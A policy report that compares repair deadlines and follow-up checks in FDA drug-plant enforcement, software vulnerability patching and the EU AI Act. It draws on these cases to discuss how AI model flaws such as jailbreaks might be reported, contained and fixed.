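| Study | Enforcement measured | What it compares | Period for an effect | Result |
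|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | Warning letter to at least one maker of the drug | 118 sterile injectable drugs | Two years | Chance of a shortage 68.8%, against an average of 60.7% |
| Stomberg | Number of inspections leading to citations | Monthly national totals | Six months | More new shortages after more citations |
| Wang and colleagues | Grade of the inspection | Individual plants | One year | Shortages 96.4% less likely after OAI, 77.2% less likely after VAI |

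GAO's result depends heavily on three large plants. A few factories make most of these drugs, so one warning letter can affect many of them. A single plant that received a letter in 2012 made 22 of the 118. GAO also recognised that bad manufacturing could lead to both the letter and the shortage, and it agreed when HHS, FDA's parent department, warned against concluding that letters cause shortages. The 2016 report is therefore a weak basis for treating factories leniently. Its estimates were larger for drugs that had lost suppliers and for drugs with generic versions, where low profits give other companies little reason to increase production.

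Stomberg's data have a similar problem, because he could not match inspected plants to the drugs they made. His estimates imply that ten more inspections with citations a month for seven months would be associated with about 1.4 extra new shortages a month among injectable drugs, and about the same number among other drugs. Each group averaged about five new shortages a month. But the model explains only about 16% of the variation in new shortages, the link was weaker when he counted all inspections, not just those with citations, and he warns against reading too much into the result.

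Wang and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a grade from the condition of the plant that received it. They applied a method called instrumental variables to 20 years of FDA inspection data. An instrument is something that changes a plant's grade and affects shortages only through that grade. In an invented example, FDA assigns strict and lenient inspectors to plants at random. Some plants then get worse grades than others of the same quality, and any later difference in shortages would have to come from the grades. Inspector assignment would not be a valid instrument if FDA sent its strictest inspectors to plants that made scarce drugs.

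Good instruments are hard to find. Stomberg considered using changes in FDA's leadership or a new law on generic drug fees as instruments, but his data covered too few such changes. Researchers can test some of the assumptions behind an instrument, but they usually have to defend the most important one by argument: that the instrument affects the outcome only through the factor being studied.

The size of the effect is also a reason for caution. A 96.4% fall would nearly eliminate shortages at plants with an OAI grade, even though some plants stop production to make repairs. An estimate of this kind usually applies to borderline plants, whose grade could have gone either way, and these probably need smaller repairs than a plant that has to rebuild a filling line. The study is therefore good evidence that FDA need not hesitate to give a borderline plant an OAI grade, but weaker evidence about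 the worst plants, where the fear of shortages is greatest.

Gies Business' *Study* (2025), a summary from the business school of two of the researchers, gives their explanation that a plant that has to deal with quality problems usually also makes its production more consistent, so it is less likely to break down later. The summary describes a VAI grade as suggesting action without requiring it, yet shortages fell by 77.2% after that grade. If both estimates are right, most of the benefit came without the strongest obligation to respond. That obligation may still reduce the risk further, since the remaining risk was much smaller after an OAI grade (3.6% of the original, against 22.8%).

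Strict enforcement could still cause shortages at first and prevent them later. Stomberg argues that companies decide how much to spend on quality partly by guessing how likely an inspection is. If FDA suddenly inspects more often, it will catch plants that had counted on fewer visits, and some will have to stop production. If FDA then lowers its standards to protect supply, companies learn that they can ignore its threats, and they invest less in quality. The reported advice to Intas carries this risk, even if it kept patients supplied in the short run. A regulator in that position could let production continue under extra controls while holding the company to a repair deadline.

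### Why the effect of a deadline is still unknown

None of these studies isolates the effect of a deadline. Anand and colleagues and Cuddy and colleagues measured time since an inspection, Ball and colleagues studied inspectors and recalls, and Wang and colleagues estimated the effect of a grade. An OAI grade can lead to a demand for a written plan, a public warning letter, a block on new drug approvals and another inspection, as well as a deadline. Any of these could produce the improvement.

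FDA's system also makes the effect of a deadline hard to measure. Every company gets the same 15 working days to answer a warning letter, so researchers can't compare companies given different limits. Completion dates do vary, but companies propose them, and a company with a harder repair will usually ask for longer. A simple comparison could therefore make long deadlines look harmful when the difficulty of the repairs caused the worse results.

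To find out, FDA could set aside violations that put patients in immediate danger, group the rest by type and severity, and randomly assign shorter or longer deadlines within each group. Inspectors who did not know which deadline a plant had been given would visit unannounced, once soon after the repair and again a year or two later. The second visit matters because a short deadline might lead to quick repairs that don't last.

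Without a test like that, the evidence for reinspecting plants is stronger than the evidence for any particular number of days. Two studies of drug plants found worse compliance after longer gaps, and the device study gives a reason to send a different inspector. Requiring a response probably helps too, but the evidence for this comes mainly from one study and depends on its choice of instrumental variable.

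## Drug companies that missed deadlines or broke the rules again

Individual cases give some idea of why one company finishes a repair while another promises the same repair for a decade, which statistics on thousands of inspections can't show. Schering-Plough met the deadlines in a court order, then closed one of the plants it had been repairing. A factory in Mohali, India, got permission to resume production and later broke the rules again. Another Indian factory, in Halol, kept sending some drugs to the US after the FDA had banned the rest.

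### How a consent decree checks a repair

When warning letters fail, the Justice Department can sue on FDA's behalf, and the company can agree to a consent decree instead of fighting the case. Because a judge signs the decree, a company that disobeys it is in contempt of court. Unlike a warning letter, a decree can require the company to get FDA's agreement to the repair dates and to pay if it misses them.

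Schering-Plough, which made the allergy drug Claritin, agreed to a decree in May 2002. FDA inspectors had found serious, repeated violations at four of its plants in New Jersey and Puerto Rico since 1998, according to CBS News' *Drug Maker's Dubious Distinction*. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey's *Consent Decree of Permanent Injunction* set up the following checks:

1. The company writes a repair plan with a date for each significant step, and FDA has to agree to both the plan and the dates.
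2. The company hires outside experts, who certify in writing that each drug's manufacturing process works reliably and, at the end, that the whole plan is complete.
3. If the experts can't certify a process, they tell the company and FDA at the same time. The company then has 30 days to propose a correction and a new date.
4. FDA can reject a certificate, inspect without notice and bill the company for the inspection.
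5. Outside experts inspect each plant once a year, four times in all.
6. After five years without notice of a significant violation, the company can ask the court to end the decree.

Schering-Plough had 90 days to submit a plan. It told its investors that FDA did not accept the plan until May 2003, a year after the decree. The plan included redesigning 23 quality systems while all four plants stayed open.

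### What Schering-Plough paid, and what it repaired

Schering-Plough had to pay $500 million, half within ten days and half within a year. The decree calls this payment disgorgement, meaning the surrender of profits, rather than a fine. FDA could also charge $15,000 per business day for each late step, up to $50 million a year. A step that ran a full year late would have cost about $3.75 million, so it would have taken about 13 such steps to reach the yearly limit.

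Once the final date for certifying the drugs had passed, FDA could replace the daily charge with 24.6% of net sales of every drug that still had no certificate. This was more than the daily charge for any drug with sales above roughly $15 million a year. The company also had to stop making most drugs that were six months late, unless FDA let it continue and pay.

These charges applied only to drugs the company kept selling, so it could also avoid them by dropping a product. By the time it signed the decree, it had already stopped making dozens of products at the four plants.

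Schering-Plough finished all 212 significant steps and 30 validation actions by the deadline of 31 December 2005, according to Pink Sheet's *Schering back in good graces* (2006). Completed steps show effort, and the work still needed outside certification and FDA's approval. The end of the decree is better evidence that the fixes held. Schering-Plough announced in August 2007 that the court had dissolved the decree without opposition from FDA, which suggests that the agency had reported no significant violation for five years.

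Five months after finishing the work, the company announced that it would close its Manati plant in Puerto Rico by the end of 2006, FDAnews reported. It also cut jobs at the other three plants, though PharmTech reported that about 475 people would keep theirs at Las Piedras. The company expected the cuts to save $100 million a year, and the cost of running plants to the decree's standard may have been one reason for them.

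Besides the decree, Schering-Plough faced a one-year FDA delay in launching Clarinex, the successor to Claritin. The company later paid $165 million to shareholders who had accused it of hiding how serious the problems were, according to The Gold Sheet's *A decade later, GMP problems cost Schering-Plough another $165 million*.

### Genzyme's two sets of deadlines

Genzyme, a Massachusetts biotechnology company, signed a decree in May 2010. WBUR's *Cambridge Pharmaceutical Company Fined $175M* (2010) explains that contamination at its Allston plant had led to shortages of Cerezyme and Fabrazyme, two drugs for rare inherited diseases. The company paid $175 million and accepted separate deadlines for containing the problem and repairing the plant.

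The first deadlines required Genzyme to move vial filling out of Allston. It had about six months for products sold in the US and until the end of August 2011 for the rest. If it missed either date, it would owe 18.5% of revenue from anything it filled there afterwards, according to BioCentury's *Genzyme, FDA finalize Consent Decree* (2010).

Genzyme expected to take two to three years to repair the plant. FDA could charge the company $15,000 a day for each affected drug if it missed a milestone in that work, as Bionity's *Genzyme Announces Final Terms of FDA Consent Decree* reports. After the repairs, the consulting firm Quantic would oversee the company for five more years and write annual reports, according to PharmTech.

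OpenAI repaired GPT-4o in the same two stages, a quick rollback and a slower change to training, but no outside body set a deadline for either. Genzyme's decree is a useful example of how to separate the two stages. The 2010 announcements contain only terms and forecasts, however, so they don't show whether this approach works.

### Ranbaxy, and a plant that failed twice

Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, had poor manufacturing and, worse, gave FDA false data, including backdated tests and results for which no test samples existed, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories*. FDA sent the company its first warning letter in 2002 and blocked drugs from two of its Indian plants in 2008.

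The decree of January 2012 required Ranbaxy to bring in an outside expert to review the affected plants and its drug applications, submit to outside audits afterwards and create an office of data reliability. The decree contained no financial penalty for past conduct, as Pink Sheet noted, but in May 2013 Ranbaxy pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay $500 million.

The decree originally covered four plants but allowed FDA to add others if inspections went badly, according to FDAnews' *Ranbaxy Forfeits Exclusivity for Three ANDAs Under Consent Decree* (2012). FDA added the Mohali plant in September 2013. According to FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma*, Sun Pharma, another Indian company, completed its takeover of Ranbaxy in March 2015, and FDA inspected Mohali in November 2016 and let it resume production for the US in March 2017.

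FDA's *Consent Decree Correspondence / Non-Compliance Letter* (2023) describes serious violations that inspectors found when they returned in August 2022. An employee had recorded taking water samples at particular taps and times, but badge records showed that the employee was in a different building. Tablets of clonazepam, a sedative, contained traces of clozapine, an antipsychotic that the plant had made on the same equipment. The plant had also rejected 17 batches of another drug because the tablets failed tests of how they dissolve. It tried to correct the problem in September 2021 and kept making the drug, although the correction did not appear to make the process reliable enough.

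Backdating, one of the reasons for the original decree, had returned. In January 2020 Sun's chief data reliability officer received a report of two incidents, interviewed the accused employees and started training. FDA judged this inadequate because the officer had not interviewed several of the people who reviewed the records or fully investigated earlier backdating. So the company's channel for reporting false records worked, but its investigation was too narrow to establish the extent of the problem.

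False records are especially damaging because the FDA and outside experts rely on records to judge every other repair. The badge data were useful because a door system had collected them automatically for a different purpose. Automatic logs could similarly help check an AI developer's account of its own tests, provided the developer can't edit them.

Because Mohali was still under the decree, FDA could act without a new lawsuit, but it took almost nine months. In May 2023 it ordered Sun to hire an independent expert to watch the plant make and test its drugs, examine the raw data and certify every batch bound for the US for at least 12 months. Sun had already paused production for the US, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA orders Sun to hire manufacturing consultant for troubled plant*. Early in 2026 the credit-rating agency ICRA still listed Mohali among Sun's plants with regulatory problems.

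The study of decay at drug plants found that acquisitions seemed to stop compliance from getting worse. The Mohali plant is at least one exception, and its new owner, Sun, may be part of the reason. RAPS reported that an FDA warning letter about Sun's plant in Dadra listed faults also cited in letters from 2017 and 2019. If the cause is how a company manages quality, repairing one plant won't remove it.

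### When the company hires its own certifier

In all these decrees, the company pays the experts who certify its repairs. An expert who often refuses to certify them may worry about losing that client or future ones. Schering-Plough's decree barred experts from having financial ties to the company but made an exception for consulting agreements, which are the most obvious source of pressure. At Genzyme, Quantic was also going to oversee a plan it had helped to write, so it could not criticise the plan without criticising its own work.

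The reporting rules gave some protection, because Schering-Plough's experts had to send FDA their reasons for refusing to certify a process without waiting for the company's permission. But their yearly inspection reports went to the chief executive, who had 60 days to pass them on with a response.

A mistaken certificate could also save the company money on charges for lateness. If the company reported on time that a step was complete, or its expert certified a drug on time, FDA assumed that this was correct until somebody objected. In most cases the daily charge then ran from the date of the objection, not from the missed deadline.

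These cases don't prove that paid certifiers approve bad work, and no certifier in them was caught doing so. Government inspectors can also be too optimistic. The FDA itself inspected Mohali before letting it reopen, though the plant may have been in good order then and declined later. Watching the work, as the 2023 order requires, should make false records harder to use whoever employs the expert, though Sun still chooses and pays that expert.

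### Drugs that FDA would not ban

Sun's factory in Halol never belonged to Ranbaxy and was not covered by Ranbaxy's decree. In September 2014, FDA inspectors found water dripping from the ceiling into buckets in an area for making sterile drugs. By February 2015 Sun was reporting more than 120 fixes, and it later pledged to spend $218 million on improvements, according to letters that the news organisation ProPublica obtained by suing the FDA.

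Inspectors kept finding problems at the plant. In December 2018 they noted that it had corrected earlier faults, but a month later Sun recalled 135,000 vials of a muscle relaxant because of glass particles. FDA banned the plant's drugs from the US in December 2022, more than eight years after the 2014 inspection, but immediately exempted more than a dozen of them to prevent shortages.

There is a serious argument for exempting some drugs. The exempt drugs included treatments for cancer and epilepsy, and a patient who can't get one may be in more danger than a patient who takes a drug from a badly run factory. FDA required extra testing with outside oversight before the drugs could be shipped. One former official told ProPublica that these safeguards made the odds of an unsafe or ineffective drug tiny.

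That argument depends on the tests being reliable. In 2019 inspectors found that Halol's staff could edit microbiological results without supervision. FDA did not routinely test the exempt drugs itself. Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug centre for more than two decades, said testing was expensive and budgets were tight, but acknowledged that regular checks would have increased confidence in the drugs.

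Inspectors returned to Sun Pharma's Halol plant in June 2025 and found almost the same faults as in 2014. *FDA Prohibits Sun Pharma Halol Plant from Exporting Drugs to US* (Hollan, 2025) reported that FDA graded the plant Official Action Indicated (OAI) and kept both the ban on exports to the US and the exemptions for drugs in shortage. By then only five drugs were exempt, because FDA withdraws an exemption when it no longer fears a shortage.

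Nobody knows whether the exempt drugs hurt anyone. ProPublica found more than 600 complaints about exempt drugs from Halol and two Intas factories, including reports of about 70 hospitalisations and nine deaths. Such complaints can't establish the cause, since the patients' illnesses or normal side effects may have been responsible. But FDA did not actively look for patterns in the complaints that might have helped show whether the drugs were harmful.

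Schering-Plough's decree handled the same problem better. It exempted 12 medically necessary products from the ban on distribution, but an outside expert had to review the records of each new batch before release until the manufacturing process was certified. The company generally couldn't drop one of these drugs without FDA's approval or a year's notice. It still had to get them certified by a set date and could be charged for lateness. At Halol, the exemption required extra testing, but the ban set no deadline for repairs, so Sun could keep selling its hardest-to-replace drugs indefinitely. The same problem could arise with an AI model that hospitals or power companies can't quickly replace.

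### How the cases compare

| Case | Penalty | Who checks the repair | Follow-up | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schering-Plough | $500 million, plus charges for late steps and uncertified drugs | Company-paid experts and FDA | Four yearly expert inspections per plant; decree ended after five years | No sign of any during the decree; one plant closed |
| Genzyme | $175 million, plus charges for missed dates | Company-paid consultant that helped write the plan, and FDA | Five years after the repair | Unknown from the 2010 announcements |
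| Mohali | No production for the US from 2013 to 2017; Ranbaxy paid $500 million separately | Company-paid expert and FDA | More than 12 years so far | Serious violations in 2022, including backdating |
| Halol | Import ban from 2022, with exemptions | FDA inspections; company testing of exempt drugs with outside oversight | Repeated inspections since 2014 | Similar faults for 11 years |

Ranbaxy paid as much as Schering-Plough, but its Mohali plant still failed again, so a large payment does not guarantee a lasting repair. The charges for lateness may have influenced Schering-Plough more than the $500 million did, because it could still avoid them. But the companies differed in many other ways, including whether FDA could trust their records, and two cases are too few to show which difference mattered. Long follow-up did not prevent the repeat failure at Mohali, though it gave FDA a quick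 legal way to respond.

These cases can show how a repair succeeds or fails, but not how often, because they are not a random sample. Companies under decrees have usually failed several times already, and journalists write about the largest penalties and the worst factories.

Broader counts are mixed. BioPharm International (2004) reported that only one company in the previous ten years had met all the requirements of a decree, but decrees last for years and many were still running. Most of the factories on ProPublica's list of exemptions are no longer under a ban. FDA lifts a ban when it is satisfied with the repairs, so many of those factories probably did improve, although FDA was also satisfied with Mohali in 2017.

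## What software security shows about short deadlines

Software is a closer comparison for AI models than drug factories are. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers within hours, while a drug company may need months to rebuild a filling line. Outsiders often find software flaws before the maker does, and attackers look for them, as they do with AI models. Security researchers have also counted some of the software repairs that failed.

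Makers and users of software face different deadlines. Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, reports flaws privately and gives the maker 90 days to fix them. If no fix appears, it publishes the details, which pressures the maker and warns its customers but also helps attackers. Users face a deadline when an authority orders them to install an existing patch, as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) does with federal agencies. Delay is risky because attackers can compare the patched program with the old one and work out what was wrong.

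### CISA's three-day limit

The current rules for civilian agencies are in CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a directive from June 2026. The deadline for each flaw depends on four questions:

1. Can outsiders reach the affected system over a public network?
2. Is the flaw on CISA's list of those that attackers are known to have used?
3. Can an attacker automate the whole attack?
4. Would the attack give total control of the system, or only partial control?

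CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all 16 possible combinations of answers. If "total control" counts as a yes, the deadline depends mostly on the number of yes answers.

| Yes answers | Usual deadline | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | 3 days | None |
| 2 | 14 days | 60 days if the two are automation and total control |
| 1 | 60 days | 14 days if attackers have used the flaw; next major upgrade if the only yes is total control |
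| 0 | Next major upgrade | None |

A flaw that attackers have already used always has a deadline of 14 days or less, while one that would give them total control has no fixed deadline if the other three answers are no. CISA therefore gives more weight to the likelihood of an attack than to the damage it could do. That makes sense for an agency with thousands of flaws to fix, but it would be harder to defend for an AI model whose worst misuse is unlikely but catastrophic. Under these rules, a flaw in a public chatbot would rarely get more than 14 days, since anyone can reach the chatbot and attackers can usually automate their prompts.

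The deadline depends on the facts, as Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, points out. Suppose attackers are using an automated attack that gives them partial control of a public website. The agency has three days to fix the flaw. If it takes the site off the internet, it has 14 days, but it must still fix the flaw. At Sun Pharma's Halol plant, by contrast, the FDA let some drugs through under extra testing and set no date for repairing the plant.

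For the most dangerous flaws that attackers have already used, the agency also has to check whether anyone has broken in, because a patch doesn't remove an intruder. CISA's guidance tells agencies to save evidence before they patch and to finish a report on the possible break-in within 72 hours. An AI developer that has blocked a jailbreak could similarly search its logs for people who had already used it.

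CISA can do some of the checking itself. CISA (2026) requires agencies to keep their systems open to its scans and to confirm their public internet addresses every quarter. FDA has to arrange a visit to inspect a foreign factory, but CISA can scan systems without a visit. Its scans can still miss systems that an agency forgot to list. A regulator could test a public AI model from outside in much the same way, without telling the developer when.

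The three-day limit is a judgment about what agencies can manage. CISA's Chris Butera said that CISA chose three days over a limit such as 24 hours because three days was fast and agencies would be able to meet it, according to Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026). At one large agency, only 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group, and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, expects three-day deadlines to be more common than that. He doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them, CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports.

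Agencies may also struggle to work out which deadline applies. CISA publishes ratings for every question except the first, but it had rated only 45.8% of known flaws when the directive came out, according to Garrity's *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines*. His company, VulnCheck, sells the missing ratings, so it has an interest in pointing out the gap.

Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the new limits, so it is too early for results. CISA was already setting deadlines of a few days in October, when it told agencies to fix flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, by that Thursday. *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that attackers could use the flaws to take over government web servers without a password.

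### How slowly patches reach users

CISA's previous directive, from 2021, was simpler. It gave agencies 14 days to fix a newer flaw on the list and six months to fix an older one, according to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026). Agencies had to report their progress, but CISA did not penalise those that missed the deadline, as SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes.

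In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose to 43 days, about three times the federal limit for newer flaws. These figures come from a Verizon report that CISA quoted when it announced the new directive. The median presumably covers only the flaws that organisations fixed, so the typical flaw probably stayed open longer.

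The figures cover organisations in general, but CISA's deadlines bind only federal agencies. The figures show that publishing a list of urgent flaws is not enough to get most of them fixed. It would be more useful to know whether agencies with a deadline did better than companies without one, but the figures don't show this. The fall from 38% to 26% also doesn't prove that organisations became less careful, since they may have had more flaws to deal with.

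A fix can also be delayed when it depends on more than one company. In July 2022 a researcher told Google's Android team about a flaw in a widely used graphics chip. The team decided not to fix it, saying it was specific to certain devices, and referred it to the chip's designer, ARM. ARM released a fix in October, and in November Google found attackers using the flaw. Android did not include the fix until April 2023, nine months after the first report, according to Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023). For another flaw in ARM's graphics software, the same delay lasted 17 months, although people knew from the start that attackers were using it.

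Beer (2022), a member of Project Zero, described a similar case in which phones from Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo and Google itself still lacked a fix that ARM had released. A 90-day deadline for ARM could not have protected the phones' users, because the phone makers were holding up the fix.

AI developers that run their own models have an advantage here because they can replace a model for everyone at once. They lose that advantage when other companies run their own copies, or when the fault lies partly in a product built around the model, as it apparently did at PocketOS.

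### Patches that leave the cause in place

Stone (2021), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-the-Wild in 2020*, distinguishes correct patches from comprehensive ones. A correct patch leaves no way to exploit the flaw, and a comprehensive patch applies that fix everywhere it is needed, including to variants of the flaw. Software makers often release patches that are neither, blocking only the route used in the attack they have seen.

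Microsoft's repairs to Internet Explorer are a good example. The browser's garbage collector, which frees memory that a program no longer needs, sometimes lost track of a variable and freed memory still in use. Attackers could exploit this mistake to run their own code. In December 2018 researchers found an attack that used one such variable. In September 2019 they found another, which used the same mistake in a different function. The demonstration attack still worked after Microsoft released a patch, so the company released a second patch in November. By January 2020 attackers were exploiting the mistake again after changing a few words of code. Google attributed all four exploits in this series to the same group. Microsoft patched yet another flaw of this type in April.

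Zero-days are flaws that attackers exploit before a patch is available. Project Zero found that 6 of the 24 zero-days detected in 2020 (25%) were closely related to flaws already made public, as were 17 of the 41 detected in 2022 (41%). Eight of those 17 were variants of zero-days from the previous two years, so the software's makers already knew that attackers were interested in that kind of flaw.

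The 2022 count is now old. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 zero-days in 2025 but not how many were variants, so it can't show whether patches have become more thorough.

Some of the variants were regressions, meaning old flaws that later changes reintroduced. Stone (2022) describes a flaw in WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari browser, that developers fixed in 2013. A change in 2016 undid the fix, and attackers were exploiting the flaw in 2022. The fix would have passed an effectiveness check a year after the repair, but rerunning the old test after every change might have caught the problem. Stone estimates that more comprehensive patching and regression tests could have prevented at least half of the zero-days found in the first half of 2022.

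The 41% is a share of the flaws that attackers had exploited, so it leaves out the patches that held and is not the failure rate for all patches. GAO's sample was similarly limited, because it started from factories that had received warning letters. Google gives several possible reasons for the rise since 2020. Makers may have been writing narrower patches, researchers may have become better at recognising variants, or attackers may have used variants more often.

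The counts don't show that short deadlines cause narrow patches either, because they don't include how long each maker had. Stone accepts that protecting users quickly and fixing a flaw comprehensively "can at times be in tension", and one Windows repair suggests how. In June 2020 Microsoft patched a flaw in the part of Windows that handles printing from older programs. The patch changed how an attacker had to specify a location in memory but still let the attacker choose it. Stone's team reported this in September, with a working attack, and Microsoft took about four months to release a more complete patch. That is longer than Project Zero's 90-day deadline, even though Microsoft had already worked on the flaw for the first patch.

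To avoid narrow patches, Stone recommends looking for the root cause, searching for the same mistake elsewhere, and showing the planned patch to the person who reported the flaw before releasing it. The last step takes little effort, and that person already knows how to attack the product.

### Why a model fix is harder to check

Engineers can at least inspect a software patch, but they can still get it wrong. In November 2019 Google patched a flaw in how its Chrome browser handled loops in a program. A few months later, Sergei Glazunov of Project Zero read the patch and noticed that it relied on the size of each step staying the same. He wrote a loop that changed the step partway through, and the attack worked again. Google's next patch was more cautious but introduced a new security flaw.

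Nobody can read a retrained AI model this way. Retraining can change many of its billions of weights at once, so a reviewer can't find the mistaken assumption in a line of code. Researchers testing narrow model fixes have to look for variants by trying them.

The results are also harder to interpret. Glazunov needed only one working attack to prove that Chrome's patch was incomplete, and a developer could rerun that attack after every later change. But a prompt that fails once against an AI model may succeed on another try. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A fix that blocks 99% of attempts may therefore be good containment, but it doesn't remove the flaw, so closing the case would be a mistake.

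### Reporting flaws in AI models

Project Zero can start its 90-day deadline because it knows which company to tell. People who find a flaw in an AI model often don't know whom to tell, and the flaw may affect several companies. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. Eight coordinate with other organisations, and only three let people report anonymously. Their forms have between 7 and 53 questions. To identify the model, most ask only for its name, although developers also need to know the version and whether the person used it through a website, a direct connection or another company's product.

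Their alternative, FLARE-AI, adapts the software industry's practice of coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the affected companies before telling the public. They consulted 49 experts while designing it. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while recipients wanted detail, so FLARE-AI has six required questions and adds others depending on the answers. The finder can send the same report to several developers, coordination centres and incident registers at once.

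Saving or sending evidence of an AI flaw may also be a crime, for example when a model produces child sexual abuse material. This legal problem is rare with software bugs. Only one of the 12 existing systems gives guidance on it, and FLARE-AI adds some.

Sending one report to every affected developer would start all their deadlines on the same day. They would still finish their fixes at different times, and publishing the details after the first fix would expose people using the other models. Waiting for the slowest developer would remove much of the pressure that makes a disclosure deadline work. Copies of open-weight models would remain vulnerable either way, so for some AI flaws it may be better to publish that the flaw exists and who has fixed it, but keep the working prompt private.

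## What regulators can order AI companies to fix, and by when

Since August 2026, European Union regulators have been able to make an AI company repair a model. Officials in Washington claim the same power, but they have named no law that grants it and no penalty for companies that refuse. Google's Project Zero can embarrass a slow software company and CISA can give orders to federal agencies, but neither can make an AI company repair a model.

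Most deadlines in these rules are for reporting a problem, not for fixing it. A law often requires both in the same article but sets a number of days only for the report, so the difference is easy to miss. A company can report a flaw on time and still not have fixed it months later.

### What companies must report in the EU

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. It treats general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, separately from AI systems, which are the products built on them. It puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, a legal category that covers uses such as hiring, credit checks and critical infrastructure.

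Under the European Commission's text of *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the national authorities within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days if somebody has died, and two days if the incident has badly disrupted critical infrastructure or involved widespread breaches of the law. The provider can send an incomplete report first. The authority then has seven days to act. The provider must investigate and take corrective action "without delay", but the article doesn't set a number of days for the repair.

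The law firm Freshfields explains that a serious incident must lead to one of four kinds of harm, the first of which is death or serious harm to a person. Article 73 therefore doesn't require a report about a jailbreak that nobody has yet used to cause such harm.

Providers must also tell the authorities before any investigation that would alter the system in a way that spoils later work on the cause. The rule requires notice but not permission, so it need not slow down a quick fix. A developer can usually keep a copy of the faulty model and its logs, which a drug company can't do with a contaminated filling line.

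Article 55 separately requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice suggests limits of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

### The duties that the EU postponed

Under Article 20 of the Act, a provider with reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the rules must "immediately" correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, according to Holistic AI's *Article 20*. The provider can't wait for a regulator to find the problem. If the system endangers people, the provider must also investigate the cause and tell the authorities what it has done. The article doesn't require anyone else to check the correction. The maximum fine for breaking Article 20 is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

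None of this applies yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Cooley reports took effect on 27 July 2026, delayed many of the high-risk duties. The start date for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or credit checks, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Systems built into medical devices, machinery and similar products have until 2 August 2028. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect before December 2027 either.

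### Fifteen working days to fix a system

The European Commission's *Article 79* sets the one firm time limit for a repair. A market surveillance authority, the national body that polices product safety, evaluates an AI system if it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. If it finds a breach, it must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days, or sooner if the authority chooses.

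If the authority decides that the company's response is inadequate, it must restrict or ban the system in its own country, withdraw it or recall it. Other EU countries and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a practice that the Act prohibits.

The FDA also sets a limit of 15 working days, but only for replying to a warning letter, while Article 79 requires the company to finish the correction in that time. Three weeks is realistic for containment, judging by the GPT-4o rollback and the classifier that Anthropic trained against the Fable 5 jailbreak. It would be very short for finding a root cause, retraining the model and testing the result. A rushed company would probably add a filter or withdraw the product. Either satisfies Article 79 if it ends the breach, and the authority doesn't have to check again later.

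The three weeks also start only after the authority has finished its evaluation, and Article 79 sets no time limit for that. If an EU authority took as long to evaluate a flaw as the FDA took to grade foreign for-cause inspections after its reform, the flaw would stay in place for about four months, and the company would be responsible for three weeks of that time.

Article 79 has applied since 2 August 2026, but authorities have little to enforce under it yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79* lists the breaches an authority can cite when it imposes a ban. Because the high-risk requirements have been postponed, these are now mainly prohibited practices, such as social scoring, and transparency failures, such as unlabelled synthetic content. A chatbot that helps someone attack a computer network doesn't obviously fall under either category.

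National authorities also no longer supervise the best-known chatbots. Under the amended *Article 75*, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, which would include ChatGPT. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to look into it, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers.

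*Article 75a* gives the AI Office the same powers as a national authority, so the 15-day limit presumably applies as well. The Office can order a company to provide access to a system and to keep its records, and its officials can enter business premises in the EU. It can also appoint independent experts and auditors, and recover its costs from a company that has broken the rules. These auditors would not owe their jobs to the company they check, as the certifiers at Schering-Plough and Genzyme did.

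### What the Commission can do about a model

General-purpose models come under different rules, which have applied since August 2026. *Article 93* allows the European Commission to ask a provider to meet its basic duties, such as documentation. The Commission can ask for measures to reduce a risk if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk to the EU. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, though a recall can't retrieve copies of open weights that people have already downloaded.

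The article uses the word "request", but under *Article 101* the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to carry out a requested measure. The maximum is again 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. The Commission has to hear the company first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

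Article 93 sets no deadline. The Commission can presumably name one in each request, as it must when it demands documents, but it doesn't have to require a fix within any particular time. It does consider how long a breach lasted when it decides on a fine, so delay could cost a company money. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments but gives no amount, whereas Schering-Plough knew in advance how much it would owe for each day it was late.

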